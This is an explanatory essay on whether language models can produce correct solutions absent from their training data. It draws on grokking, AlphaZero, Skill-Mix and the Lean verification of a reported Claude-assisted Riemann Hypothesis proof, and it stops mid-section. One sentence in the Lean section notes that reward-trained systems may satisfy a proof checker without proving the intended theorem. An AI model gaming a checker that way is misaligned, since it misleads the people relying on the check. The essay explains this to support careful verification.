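# Can AI systems produce correct solutions that were not in their training data, and can anyone show it?

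## What is being claimed, and what would "absent from the training data" mean?

A large language model is an artificial intelligence system that generates text, computer code or mathematical proofs after training on a very large collection of documents. People disagree about two questions, which they often confuse. The first is whether a model that learned from human documents can ever produce a correct solution that was not in its training data. The second is whether anyone can show that the data lacked a particular solution. This is hard to show because the data run to trillions of words, the developer does not release most of them, and the solution may appear there in other words or another language.

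Many of the disputed cases come from mathematics, because mathematicians can determine whether a proof is correct without knowing where it came from. In January 2026 the dispute was about some of the lesser problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. By November it had extended to the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on the distribution of prime numbers. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, had announced a proof he found with the company's model Claude.

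### How a model learns and how it answers

Developers first cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model itself is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers. These numbers are the weights. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. In the first stage of training, a program runs the network on real documents, compares its probabilities with the token that actually follows, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. For a document with tokens x₁, …, x_T and a network with weights w, training pushes down the quantity

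L(w) = − Σₜ log p_w(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

which is small when the network gave a high probability to each token in turn.

This training procedure has no step that stores documents for later retrieval. The tokens usually far outnumber the weights, so the weights cannot hold a complete copy of the data, although models do reproduce some passages word for word. Learning a regularity that helps with many documents lowers L with less of the model's capacity than storing each document separately would. Much of the dispute is over whether the result amounts to a procedure or a blurred store of examples, which is an empirical question.

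Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the model on judgements of its own output. People compare the model's answers, or a program marks them, and further training makes the better answers more probable. In mathematics and programming, a verifier can do the marking. A verifier is a procedure that accepts correct solutions and rejects wrong ones. The model attempts the same problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to the accepted attempts. *Does AI create new ideas, or just repeat old ones?*, a January 2026 New York Times article carried by The Star, reports that companies such as OpenAI and Google had begun to improve their systems through this kind of trial and error about eighteen months earlier.

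Reinforcement learning makes "training data" harder to define. During training, a model may find a correct solution that no document contained, and rewarding that solution then encodes it in the weights. Training data therefore has to mean everything developers used to adjust the weights, including web text, licensed and synthetic text, user conversations, and the tasks and rewards of later training stages. Under that definition, a model's own discovery can become part of its training data, so a solution can be in the data even if no human wrote it.

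To produce an answer, a program passes the question to the network, which computes a probability for each possible next token. The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process, which is called sampling. Because the draws are random, two runs on the same question can differ, and a claim that a model "can" solve a problem may rest on one success among thousands of attempts. Current systems work through a problem at length in text, sometimes for hours, before giving a final answer.

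An answer can also come from outside the training data. With web access, the model can output a search query, which other software runs before adding the retrieved pages to the model's input. The answer may then come from a page that appeared after the training cutoff, the date after which, according to the developer, no material entered the training data. Software can also run code that the model wrote and return the result, so an exhaustive calculation can produce an answer that neither the data nor the model's weights could supply. Users contribute material as well. According to The Star, mathematicians Kevin Barreto and Liam Price used GPT-5 on an open Erdős problem and nudged it in a new direction when its proof did not do quite what they wanted.

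### Two arguments that can both be right

The argument that AI systems can produce such solutions goes as follows.

1. Training can leave a general procedure in a model's weights, and not only a store of particular questions and answers.
2. A general procedure gives correct outputs on cases whose answers nobody supplied.
3. Some of those cases are problems that people care about and had not solved.
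4. Therefore a trained system can produce correct solutions of real interest that its training data did not contain.

Arithmetic makes a strong case that a system that has learned a procedure can use it to solve new problems. There are roughly 10⁴⁰ ordered pairs of twenty-digit numbers, far more than any collection of documents could list with their products. A system that multiplied such pairs reliably, without tools, could not be looking up the answers. It is more doubtful that training produces such procedures, and that they extend from exercises to problems that experts have failed to solve, so both claims need evidence.

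The objection has a different shape.

1. Every output of a model depends on its weights, and so on its training data.
2. Outsiders cannot inspect those data, which are vast and closed and may hold an answer in a form that no search would recognise.
3. Nobody can show that a solution was absent from data that nobody outside can inspect.
4. Therefore nobody outside can show, for any given solution, that it was absent.

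The two conclusions are compatible, because models may produce solutions that their data lacked even if no one can certify a single example. The two sides conflict only if one makes a stronger claim. Enthusiasts do this when they treat the general possibility as proof of a particular case, and sceptics do it when they infer "every output was in the data" from "every output depends on the data". That inference is invalid. The result of a long multiplication depends on the multiplication table that a child learned at school, but the table does not contain the result.

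The objection's third premise can also be challenged. Researchers can show that a solution was absent by inspecting the training data, which some developers publish. They might instead deliberately withhold a case from training and test the model on it (a held-out example), or use a question that did not exist before the training cutoff. The sceptical conclusion therefore depends on how a given model can be checked, and it could weaken as the methods improve.

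### From Lovelace to the Riemann Hypothesis

This dispute is older than machine learning. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine could not originate anything but could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. She also wrote that it could solve a formula nobody had worked out before, as long as people knew the series of operations. On her view, then, the engine could produce new values but not new methods, though later writers have often read her as denying that it could produce anything new.

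Turing (1950) answered Lovelace in the paper that proposed the imitation game, his test of whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that the machines of her day gave her no reason to credit them with originality, but added that this did not prove they lacked it. He answered the complaint that a machine can never do anything really new by asking who can be certain that his own original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". His reply counts against holding machines to a standard that every human mathematician would fail, but it gives no reason to think that a machine has produced anything new.

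Turing also remarked that machines often surprised him. He thought the view that they cannot do so came from a fallacy especially common among philosophers and mathematicians, who assume that a mind presented with a fact immediately knows all its consequences. A person can know the rules of chess without knowing which side wins from a given position. Anyone who says that an answer was "already there" because the training data imply it relies on a similar assumption.

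His paper also described a kind of machine to which Lovelace's condition would not apply. He suggested programming a child's mind rather than an adult's and then teaching it, partly with rewards and punishments, where a reward signal raises the probability of the behaviour that came before it. This is recognisably reinforcement learning. Nobody writes down the series of operations for a system that learns this way, so the machine no longer does only what people know how to order it to do. The sceptic has to look for the source of its answers in what it learned from.

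*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, gave that scepticism its best-known modern form. It discussed the costs and risks of ever larger language models, and described such a model as a system that joins pieces of language from its training data according to their statistics, without reference to meaning. "Stochastic parrots" became shorthand for the view that models repeat and recombine. In 2021 developers had not yet trained large models extensively against verifiers in mathematics, so the description fits the first stage of training better than the later ones.

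In 2023, Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik tested a related claim. They gave text descriptions of everyday objects to 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and five language models, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Excel at Imitation, but Not Innovation*. Asked which objects go together, such as a compass with a ruler, the models scored between 59% and 83%, compared with 88% for children and 84% for adults. Asked how to draw a circle without a compass, where the useful answer was a round-bottomed teapot, children chose effective tools 85% of the time and adults 95%, while the models ranged from 8% to 75%. Yiu concluded that AI "is not an innovator", but the results are weak evidence of a limit on language models in general, because scores varied so widely between models and the best model was ten points behind the children.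 The results also apply to models from 2023, and later ones may perform differently.

By January 2026, sceptics were judging AI's work in research mathematics. Commenting on a newly solved Erdős problem, Terence Tao of UCLA said the AI resembled "a really clever student who has memorised everything for the test". Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on the Erdős problems, was impressed. But he told the New York Times, in an article carried by The Star, that he had seen no evidence of AI generating ideas that humans could not, and would be surprised to see any soon.

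More recent statements make stronger claims about capability. In October, seven specialists in computer-checked mathematics wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) that AI "has become remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally". In November, Alpöge wrote in the note that Mint quotes that, on the Riemann Hypothesis, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He is an Anthropic employee describing an Anthropic product, and his remark is about who did the work, not what the training data held. But it clearly expresses the view that the system contributed something its human partner did not have.

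Sceptics have changed their argument in response. ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*, a Czech report that draws on the New York Times, describes doubts about whether the systems think creatively or complete the last steps after borrowing ideas from human mathematicians. These doubts followed OpenAI's release of hundreds of mathematical results in October 2026. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had worked on the Navier–Stokes problem that OpenAI claimed to have solved, said it was still unclear whether mathematicians who use these models had unknowingly given them the information that let them finish first. Few people in this exchange deny that the machine can output a correct proof of a hard theorem, but they disagree about where the ideas came from.

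### Six grades of absence

"It was not in the training data" can mean different things, and much of the disagreement comes from people who mean different ones. A simple example can separate these meanings. In *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity*, Duede compares several ways to find the sum of the first hundred positive integers, which is 5050. Suppose a model states this sum with a short proof after an editor has deleted more and more of its training data. Each deletion gives a stronger sense of "absent".

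1. *No verbatim copy.* The editor deletes every document with the line "1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5050". An exact text search is enough to confirm that she succeeded.
2. *No paraphrase or translation.* She also deletes the English textbook that states the sum in words and the German one that does the same.
3. *No equivalent result under another name.* If 101 people all shake hands with one another once, the first shakes 100 hands, the next has 99 left to shake, and so on down to 1. The total is 5050 handshakes. A puzzle book with that figure contains the answer without any mention of adding up integers, and so does a table that lists the number of ways to choose two objects from 101. The editor deletes those as well.
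4. *Parts present but never joined.* One remaining document arranges dots in a triangle, with one dot in the top row and 100 in the bottom row. Another explains that the number of dots in a rectangle is the product of its sides. No document fits two copies of the triangle together into a rectangle of 100 by 101, half of which is 5050.
5. *Method present, but not this application.* With the dots gone too, the data still hold a text that adds 3 + 7 + 11 + … + 399 by pairing the first term with the last, the next with the last but one, and so on, to get fifty pairs of 402. No text applies the pairing to the numbers from 1 to 100, where it gives fifty pairs of 101.
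6. *Not derivable at feasible cost.* What remains is so little that nobody could work out the answer from it with an affordable amount of effort.

If the training data explain addition, the sum of the integers from 1 to 100 cannot reach the last grade, because ninety-nine additions produce it. Adding the integers from 1 to 10³⁰ one at a time, however, would take about thirty trillion years at a billion additions per second. The formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the same sum with one multiplication and one halving. So whether an answer is derivable with feasible effort depends on which methods the data already supply and how much effort it takes to find a better one. The definition has to limit effort because, without a limit, every provable theorem could be derived from axioms in any mathematics textbook, and nothing provable would count as absent.

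Each grade needs a different kind of checking. Software can search for a string, but recognising the handshake puzzle as the same result takes someone who understands both. The larger the literature, the less likely it is that the right person will read the right page. In October 2025, GPT-5 found existing solutions to Erdős problems, including one in a German paper. Bloom, who catalogues the problems, said he would never have found that paper on his own, according to The Star. If a specialist could miss it, a non-specialist's failed search is weak evidence of anything beyond the first grade.

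People can also agree on all the facts of a case and still disagree about whether it is novel, because they have different grades of novelty in mind. Tao said the January 2026 solution used widely known methods. Bloom said he would have told a graduate student with the same solution to submit it to a journal. Both remarks fit a result whose method was in the literature but whose application was not. Mathematicians often publish such results, though they will disappoint a reader who wants a new method.

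### New to the system and new to the world

Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science, distinguished psychological creativity, where an idea is new to the mind that has it, from historical creativity, where nobody has had it before. A schoolchild who discovers the pairing trick unaided is creative only in the psychological sense. For a language model, a solution is new to the system if neither its training data nor the text it was given contained the solution, and new to the world if no prior source exists. A prior source is a document or conversation, older than the output, that states the solution or a decisive part of it.

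A solution can be new to a model even if people already know it, as when a model proves a well-known theorem after its developers have removed every trace of that theorem from the training data. Such a rediscovery is as good as a discovery for answering whether learned systems can go beyond their data, and it is easier to study. If no person had the solution before, then no human-written document in the training data stated it. But a search of the published literature does not establish that no person had it. Someone may have worked it out in a private notebook or typed it into a chatbot, and if the developer trains on conversations, the training data can contain a solution that was never published.

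A problem's fame is evidence that no recognised solution was already public. If a complete proof of the Riemann Hypothesis had been publicly available under that name, the people who spent careers looking for one would hardly have missed it. We can therefore be about as confident as one can be in such cases that no recognised copy of Alpöge's proof had been published. The problem's fame is much weaker evidence that the proof's separate ingredients were unpublished, because they could be spread over many papers whose authors did not see how they could be used.

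Boden also sorted creativity by how it works, into three categories that resemble the middle grades of absence. Combinational creativity joins existing ideas, exploratory creativity searches within an accepted framework, and transformational creativity changes the framework. In *Creativity in Machine Learning*, a summary of a white paper, the van der Schaar Lab at Cambridge uses these categories and suggests that current models can do the first two but struggle to revise the formulation of a problem. Even if that is right, models could still produce solutions that were absent from their training data, because joining two known parts for the first time produces something that no document contained.

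The word "creative" also implies requirements that a correct solution need not meet. Duede cites Boden's test, by which a result is creative if it is novel, surprising and valuable. He also notes broad agreement among philosophers that an approach relying on luck or brute force is not creative. A computer that adds the numbers from 1 to 100 in order uses brute force, but its answer, 5050, is still correct. Someone could therefore hold that no AI system is creative and still accept that AI systems have produced correct solutions that nobody had written down.

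### What a formal check establishes

A valid solution is an answer that passes a check independent of the system that produced it, such as a formal proof, a computation or an experiment. In the laboratory sciences, the check is slow. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, uses AI systems that suggest experiments he had not considered. He told the New York Times that such a suggestion "is not a discovery. It is a proposal" (The Star carried the interview). Mathematics is unusual because a machine can carry out the whole check.

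*Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) uses a definition of formal proof that it credits to David Hilbert. A proof is a sequence of statements A₁, …, Aₙ in which every statement Aᵢ either belongs to a fixed set of axioms or follows from two earlier statements, Aⱼ and Aⱼ ⇒ Aᵢ. The last statement is the theorem. Checking a proof takes patience but no insight, because each line only has to be compared with the axioms and the lines above it.

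Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write proofs at this level of detail, and Mathlib is its shared library of definitions and theorems. A small part of the software, the kernel, applies the logical rules and accepts or rejects each step. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that checking a language model's proof with Lean is not circular, because a language model is statistical while Lean's kernel follows fixed rules literally. It adds that programmers have rewritten the kernel in several languages so that a bug in one version is unlikely to recur in another.

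Acceptance by the kernel is still only part of what a reader needs to know. The Xena blog, where mathematicians discuss their work with Lean, explains in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that Lean code carries an important signal, but that code from an AI needs some tests first. A system that developers have trained to earn rewards may find ways to satisfy a checker without proving the intended theorem. Alpöge's proof, about 17 million lines of Lean, went through all of these tests. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four criteria and how the volunteers applied them:

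1. The formal statement must say what mathematicians mean by the Riemann Hypothesis. Mathlib already contained a statement that experts had vetted.
2. The code must compile without errors. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The code must prove that statement and no easier one. Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's library with Mathlib's and found them identical.
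4. The proof must be valid. Lean's official kernel and several independent checkers accepted the export.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, added a record of his own verification. It covers all 175,187 files of the library and confirms that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

Relying on these checks still requires some trust. In August 2026 Lean's developers had to repair errors in its kernel, and Lean's creator writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) that AI agents are very effective at finding such weaknesses. One response was con-leche, a kernel with a proof of its own consistency. That proof assumes that a certain set theory is consistent, and the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still contain a bug, so the developers also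 translated con-leche into another language. Claude wrote con-leche and its consistency proof under close human supervision. Since Claude also helped to find the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a cautious reader will put more weight on third-party checkers. So many checkers agree that an error in the result looks very unlikely.

A check of this kind covers only the code. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team under Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof does not match the argument in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks that the code does reflect a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Anyone who wants to know whether the solution had a prior source therefore has two arguments to trace. Many AI results have no formal check. About 45% of the 722 papers that OpenAI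 released in October came with some Lean code, according to Xena, and the company has since withdrawn three of the papers without any because of a sign error.

A formal check also gives no evidence about where a proof came from. Lean's kernel would accept a proof copied line by line from a forgotten thesis just as it would accept a new one. Lean can therefore settle whether Alpöge's proof is correct, but not whether it was in the training data.

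A solution can be correct and new without being important. The sum of the integers from 1 to 48,611 is 1,181,538,966, which is correct, appears in few documents if any, and is useless. Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* makes the same point about research, saying that AI could generate hundreds of thousands of variations on a theorem that add very little to mathematics. In an open letter described in Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*, twenty-five leading mathematicians called problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. They also complained that rushed announcements fail to cite earlier work, which raises questions of attribution and plagiarism. Tao said in October that further blind optimisation of problem-solving alone now harms mathematics, according to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems,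 researchers ask*. Acceptance by other mathematicians takes longer than any of these checks. According to unwire.hk, the Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the Riemann Hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November, and its million-dollar prize requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

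## Can a learned system give correct answers it was never shown?

When a developer doesn't release its training data, outsiders can only guess what a model was trained on. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a small network on examples they know completely, or by drawing questions at random from a set so large that no collection of documents could contain more than a tiny fraction of the answers. These tests can show whether a model has learned a general procedure, stored in its weights, and whether that procedure works on new cases.

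### More sums than any corpus could hold

There are 9 × 10¹⁹ twenty-digit numbers, and so about 8.1 × 10³⁹ ordered pairs of them. Suppose that a model's training data run to 10¹⁴ tokens, or a hundred trillion. Writing out one sum of two such numbers takes many tokens, but let us be generous to the sceptic and suppose that every single token states a complete sum and that no sum occurs twice. The data then cover

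10¹⁴ / (8.1 × 10³⁹) ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻²⁶

of the pairs, which is fewer than one in 10²⁵. Counting a + b and b + a as the same sum roughly doubles the share, which makes no practical difference.

An examiner now draws a hundred pairs at random and asks the model for the sums, without a calculator or the ability to run code. The chance that the data contain even one of these sums is about 10⁻²⁴. A model that could only look up whole sums would almost certainly score zero, so a model that gets most of them right must be working them out. Even five correct answers would rule out lookup, but they would also show that the model's procedure usually fails.

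The argument shows only what would follow if a model succeeded, and it depends on drawing the test problems at random. Documents contain sums of small or round numbers far more often than sums of arbitrary twenty-digit numbers, so a model could answer the familiar sums from memory and fail on the rest.

A model that has memorised the parts of column addition, as a sceptic may argue, still has a procedure in the sense needed here, because it can give some 10⁴⁰ answers that it has not stored. The parts are 200 facts, which give the sum of any two digits with or without a carry, and a rule for moving the carry one column to the left.

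### Addition on a clock

The counting argument infers a procedure from a model's answers. In very small networks, researchers have been able to find the procedure itself.

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to fill in tables of operations such as addition and division modulo 97. In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. Modulo 97, they run from 0 to 96, and adding 1 to 96 gives 0. The network saw a randomly chosen part of a table and had to supply the rest. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the network could not use digits and had to learn everything about a number from the equations in which it appeared.

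For division, the researchers trained the network on half the table. It reproduced that half almost perfectly within a thousand training steps, but showed very little sign of getting the other half right until about 100,000 steps. Close to a million steps, it was almost perfect on the half left out of training. The researchers called this late jump "grokking".

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network had learned. They trained it on addition modulo 113, using about 3,800 (30%) of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 ordered pairs, and tested it on the rest. After roughly 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the test pairs rose to nearly 100%. Only about 30% of the test pairs were reversals of training pairs, such as 90 + 40 when the network had seen 40 + 90, so ignoring the order of the numbers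 cannot explain the result.

The researchers found in the weights a procedure that treats addition as rotation:

1. For a whole number k, called a frequency, the network converts the input a into the angle A = 2πka/113 and represents it by its sine and cosine. It converts b into an angle B in the same way.
2. It combines the two using the identities cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B. This amounts to rotating by A and then by B.
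3. For every possible answer c from 0 to 112, with its own angle C, it computes cos(A + B − C). The value is 1 if c is the correct answer and less than 1 otherwise.
4. It does this for five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, adds up the results for each c, and favours the c with the largest total.

For 100 + 50, the ordinary sum is 150, which is 113 + 37, so the combined rotation ends exactly where 37 sits on the circle. With only one frequency, the closest wrong answer would score cos(2π/113), or about 0.998, which is hard to tell from the correct answer's score of 1. But each frequency gives high scores to different wrong answers, so the correct answer stands out once the network adds the five scores.

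The researchers tested this account by deleting parts of the computation. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the network's output made its errors much worse, while deleting everything except the five improved its performance. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) reports replicating the result, and *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) reports a test in which the account satisfied a set of formal axioms for such explanations. Other networks solve the same problem differently. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes how Zhong and colleagues found an alternative procedure, which they named "pizza" to distinguish it from the "clock" procedure above.

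This learned system gives thousands of correct answers that are not in its training data, and every entry in that data is known. The data also contained no trigonometry. Lovelace's engine could only perform operations that people already knew how to order, whereas Nanda and colleagues needed extensive analysis to find out which operations their network was performing.

The same experiments show that training can easily produce only a memorised list of answers. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied first memorised its training examples, over about 1,400 passes. The rotation procedure then formed gradually over the next 8,000, with no visible change in accuracy. The network lost what it had memorised only after that. This change was driven largely by weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step and so favours a compact procedure over a long list. Without weight decay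 or some similar pressure, the networks never learned to answer pairs outside the training set. Power and colleagues also tried the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, and the networks only memorised the training examples, even when given 95% of the table. A perfect score on the training examples therefore doesn't show that a network has learned a procedure. These networks are also tiny, and each was trained on a single narrow task. Whether a large language model has a procedure is a separate question for each kind of problem.

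### Chess without human games

Clock arithmetic is far from the problems that experts care about. Chess is closer, because people have studied it for centuries. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned chess without seeing any human play.

AlphaZero's network takes a board position and gives a probability for each move and an estimate of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Its weights start out random. Before each move in training, the program explores 800 simulated continuations, using the network to decide which ones to explore. Training then shifts the weights so that the network's move probabilities come closer to the search's choices, and its estimates closer to the games' actual results. The improved network guides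 the search in later games. After 44 million games against itself, AlphaZero played a hundred games against Stockfish, the champion program of 2016. It won 28 and drew the other 72.

The program did not start with nothing. Silver and colleagues list what they supplied:

- the complete rules, which the program used to simulate moves, recognise the end of a game and score it;
- a way of representing the board and the possible moves as grids;
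- the typical number of legal moves, which set how much randomness to add during training;
- a maximum game length, after which the game counted as a draw.

AlphaZero had no opening book, endgame tables or human advice on the value of pieces or positions. Its search contributed substantially to its play, examining about 80,000 positions per second during matches. Stockfish examined 70 million per second, so AlphaZero was evidently more selective, but its moves came from the weights and the search together. The rules also served as a verifier that was always correct and took almost no computation to consult.

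AlphaZero's own games count as training data, so the program may have played a winning idea many times in training before using it in a match. The experiment does rule out that the idea came from a human game. Some of AlphaZero's least original moves are therefore the most informative, because during training it discovered for itself each of the twelve openings that people play most often. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* adds that researchers could accurately read many human chess concepts off the trained network's internal activity. An output can therefore match human knowledge without being copied from it. A language model's training data are full of human knowledge, so nobody could tell from its output alone whether the model had copied an answer or found it independently.

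Showing that AlphaZero also has ideas that people lack is harder. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such ideas by comparing the continuations that the program preferred with those it rejected. They treated each pattern of internal activity that was stronger along the preferred continuations as a candidate concept. They kept only concepts that a weaker version of AlphaZero lacked but could learn from examples. The first requirement removed 97.6% of the candidates. Of the concepts that the weaker version could learn, they dropped 27.1% because patterns from AlphaZero's games did not consistently describe them better than patterns from grandmasters' games.

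Four grandmasters, all of whom had held world championship titles, then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. In one position, AlphaZero moves a bishop forward to provoke a pawn advance, then retreats it to the square where the grandmaster would have put it directly. The pawn's advance weakens the black king, which makes a later queen sacrifice work, although the detour looks like a waste of time.

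This evidence is suggestive, but the study was small. It compared the players only with their own earlier scores, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may just have encouraged them to look for counterintuitive moves. The scores may also understate what the players learned. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), a preprint of the study, notes that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another one. The novelty filter compared the concepts with a sample of recorded games, so it cannot show that no player had ever thought of them. The elements of the bishop manoeuvre were familiar, but their combination surprised the grandmaster.

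AlphaZero also shows how narrow a learned ability can be. DeepMind used one general learning method but trained a separate network for each game. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

### Facts and combinations that no document contains

Language models learn from incomplete, untidy text that outsiders do not have. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) gets around this by using a fact that did not exist before the experiment. The researchers assigned random numbers to five cities, calling Paris, for example, "City 50337". They then further trained GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, on statements of the distance and direction between these numbered places and known cities. One statement put City 50337 at 16,900 km from Sydney. No statement identified it as Paris, and the researchers left out known cities within 2,000 km so that a close neighbour could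 not give away the answer.

After this training, the model could answer questions such as which country City 50337 is in or what people commonly eat there, without writing out any reasoning. It gave the right answers consistently more often than it gave those same answers when asked about the other numbered cities, which served as the baseline. OpenAI's original training data could not have stated that City 50337 is Paris, because the name was invented for the experiment. But the data may well have contained the location of Paris, which the model needed to interpret the distances.

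The researchers obtained similar results on four other tasks. Models trained only on inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could produce its definition, such as dividing by 3 and rounding down, and models trained only on individual coin tosses could identify whether the coin was biased. To find out when the inference took place, the researchers also put up to 200 training examples in GPT-3.5's prompt instead of training on them. The model then essentially failed on the city and coin tasks, which suggests that the trained models had made the inference during training rather than when questioned. The ability was unreliable, though. Even with training, the model never learned some of the functions, and GPT-4, the stronger model, did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where the researchers compared them.

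The original purpose was to find out whether developers can keep dangerous knowledge from a model by removing every document that states it. The result suggests that this may not be enough. It also means that failing to find an answer stated in the training documents does not show that the model had no way to work it out.

Skill-Mix is an attempt to apply the counting argument to ordinary language. Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Mix*, listed 101 language skills, such as metaphor or a particular form of logical argument, and 100 fairly uncommon topics, such as sewing and duelling. A program picks k skills and a topic at random, and the model has to write a few sentences on the topic that use all k skills. The number of possible assignments is

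100 × C(101, k),

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k skills from 101. This gives about 17 million assignments for k = 3 and 7.9 billion for k = 5.

These numbers are much less decisive than those for addition, since a corpus of trillions of words could in principle hold billions of short passages. Yu and colleagues therefore also estimated how rarely the skills and topics occur in text. GPT-4 did reasonably well at k = 5, and they estimate that at least a third of its correct answers there combined skills and topic in a way not found in the training data. At k = 6, they estimate that more than half did. They found no such evidence for any other model at the time.

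The Skill-Mix result is weaker than the one about random sums. Its estimate depends on assumptions about how skills are distributed in a corpus that nobody outside OpenAI has seen. Language models, including GPT-4 itself, did the grading, with spot checks by people, and judging whether a sentence is a good metaphor is more subjective than checking a sum. Still, Skill-Mix makes it implausible that GPT-4 could only reproduce combinations it had read.

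### When the familiar task changes

The most direct evidence against learned systems using general procedures comes from tests that keep a task's logic but change its conventions. In base nine, for example, the digits run from 0 to 8, so 5 + 6 = 12. A person who understands carrying can adapt the method, but a system that has mostly absorbed base-ten sums will tend to answer 11.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) applied this idea to a range of tasks, including spatial reasoning with the directions rotated. According to *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023), it tested GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2 on eleven such tasks. The models did substantially worse on the altered versions. A separate check tested whether a model had understood the changed conditions. GPT-4 usually passed it, so misunderstanding does not explain most of its errors. According to the survey, the models have some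 abstract ability but often depend on narrow procedures that do not transfer well.

The drop in accuracy shows that part of the models' ordinary score came from familiarity with the usual version. But in most cases they still did better than chance on the altered one, which recall of the usual answers alone would not explain. Skill-Mix also suggests that familiarity can raise scores. Several models that ranked above LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, an open model from Meta, on a public leaderboard did worse than it when asked to combine skills. Yu and colleagues suspect that the developers of those models had trained them on material resembling the leaderboard's questions. *GSM-Symbolic: Understanding the Limitations of Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) makes a similar criticism.

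The old scores on these tests don't establish a limit on the best current models. GPT-4 and its 2023 rivals came before developers trained models intensively on problems with a verifier, and by late 2026 specialists were describing AI as remarkably good at proving theorems. That progress doesn't establish that the gap has closed, because a model could prove hard theorems in standard notation and still lose accuracy when the conventions change. Each model has to be tested again on altered tasks that were not available when it was trained.

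### Why this does not certify a particular discovery

These results show that a learned system can give correct answers that were not in its training data. One example would be enough to show this, and the network that adds modulo 113 provides thousands. AlphaZero shows the same in games that human experts had practiced for centuries, although it had the exact rules and a search to help it.

But each experiment could be certain that the answers weren't in the training data because of a condition that a famous open problem doesn't meet. Nanda and colleagues had the complete training set. An examiner who draws twenty-digit numbers chooses at random from about 10³⁹ questions, while the Riemann Hypothesis is a single question that mathematicians have been writing about since 1859. Nobody had written about City 50337. Tests on unpublished research problems are meant to restore some of this control,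 which is missing when a company announces a proof after the fact.

A correct proof also doesn't show that the solution was absent from the training data. Suppose the training data contain forgotten solutions to fifty of a hundred open problems. A model solves forty of those fifty and ten of the other fifty, so only 20% of its correct solutions were absent from the data. If a better model solved the same forty and thirty of the other fifty, that share would rise to 43%. Even a model that did equally well on both groups would only reach 50%, the same as the share among all hundred problems.

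More generally, if c₀ is the chance that the model solves a problem whose solution its data lack, and c₁ the chance that it solves one whose solution they contain, then

odds of absence after a correct answer = odds of absence before × c₀ / c₁.

Having the solution in the training data should not make a model less likely to find it, so c₀ / c₁ is at most 1. A correct answer therefore cannot, by itself, make it more likely that the solution was absent from the data. Experiments like those described above can show that c₀ is greater than zero for some kinds of problem, and c₀ may be close to c₁ for stronger models. The odds of absence before the answer depend on what the training data contain, and we cannot learn that from the model's successes, however many there are.

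## Is an answer already in the data if the data imply it?

Whether the training data contained a solution also depends on what "contain" means. An answer is latent in the data if no training document states it but someone could derive it from the documents or by combining them. A sceptic may argue that every correct answer was already in the data, because a model only transforms its data and no transformation can add information. But if latent answers count as present, no correct answer in mathematics counts as new, even one that a person found.

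### What computation cannot add

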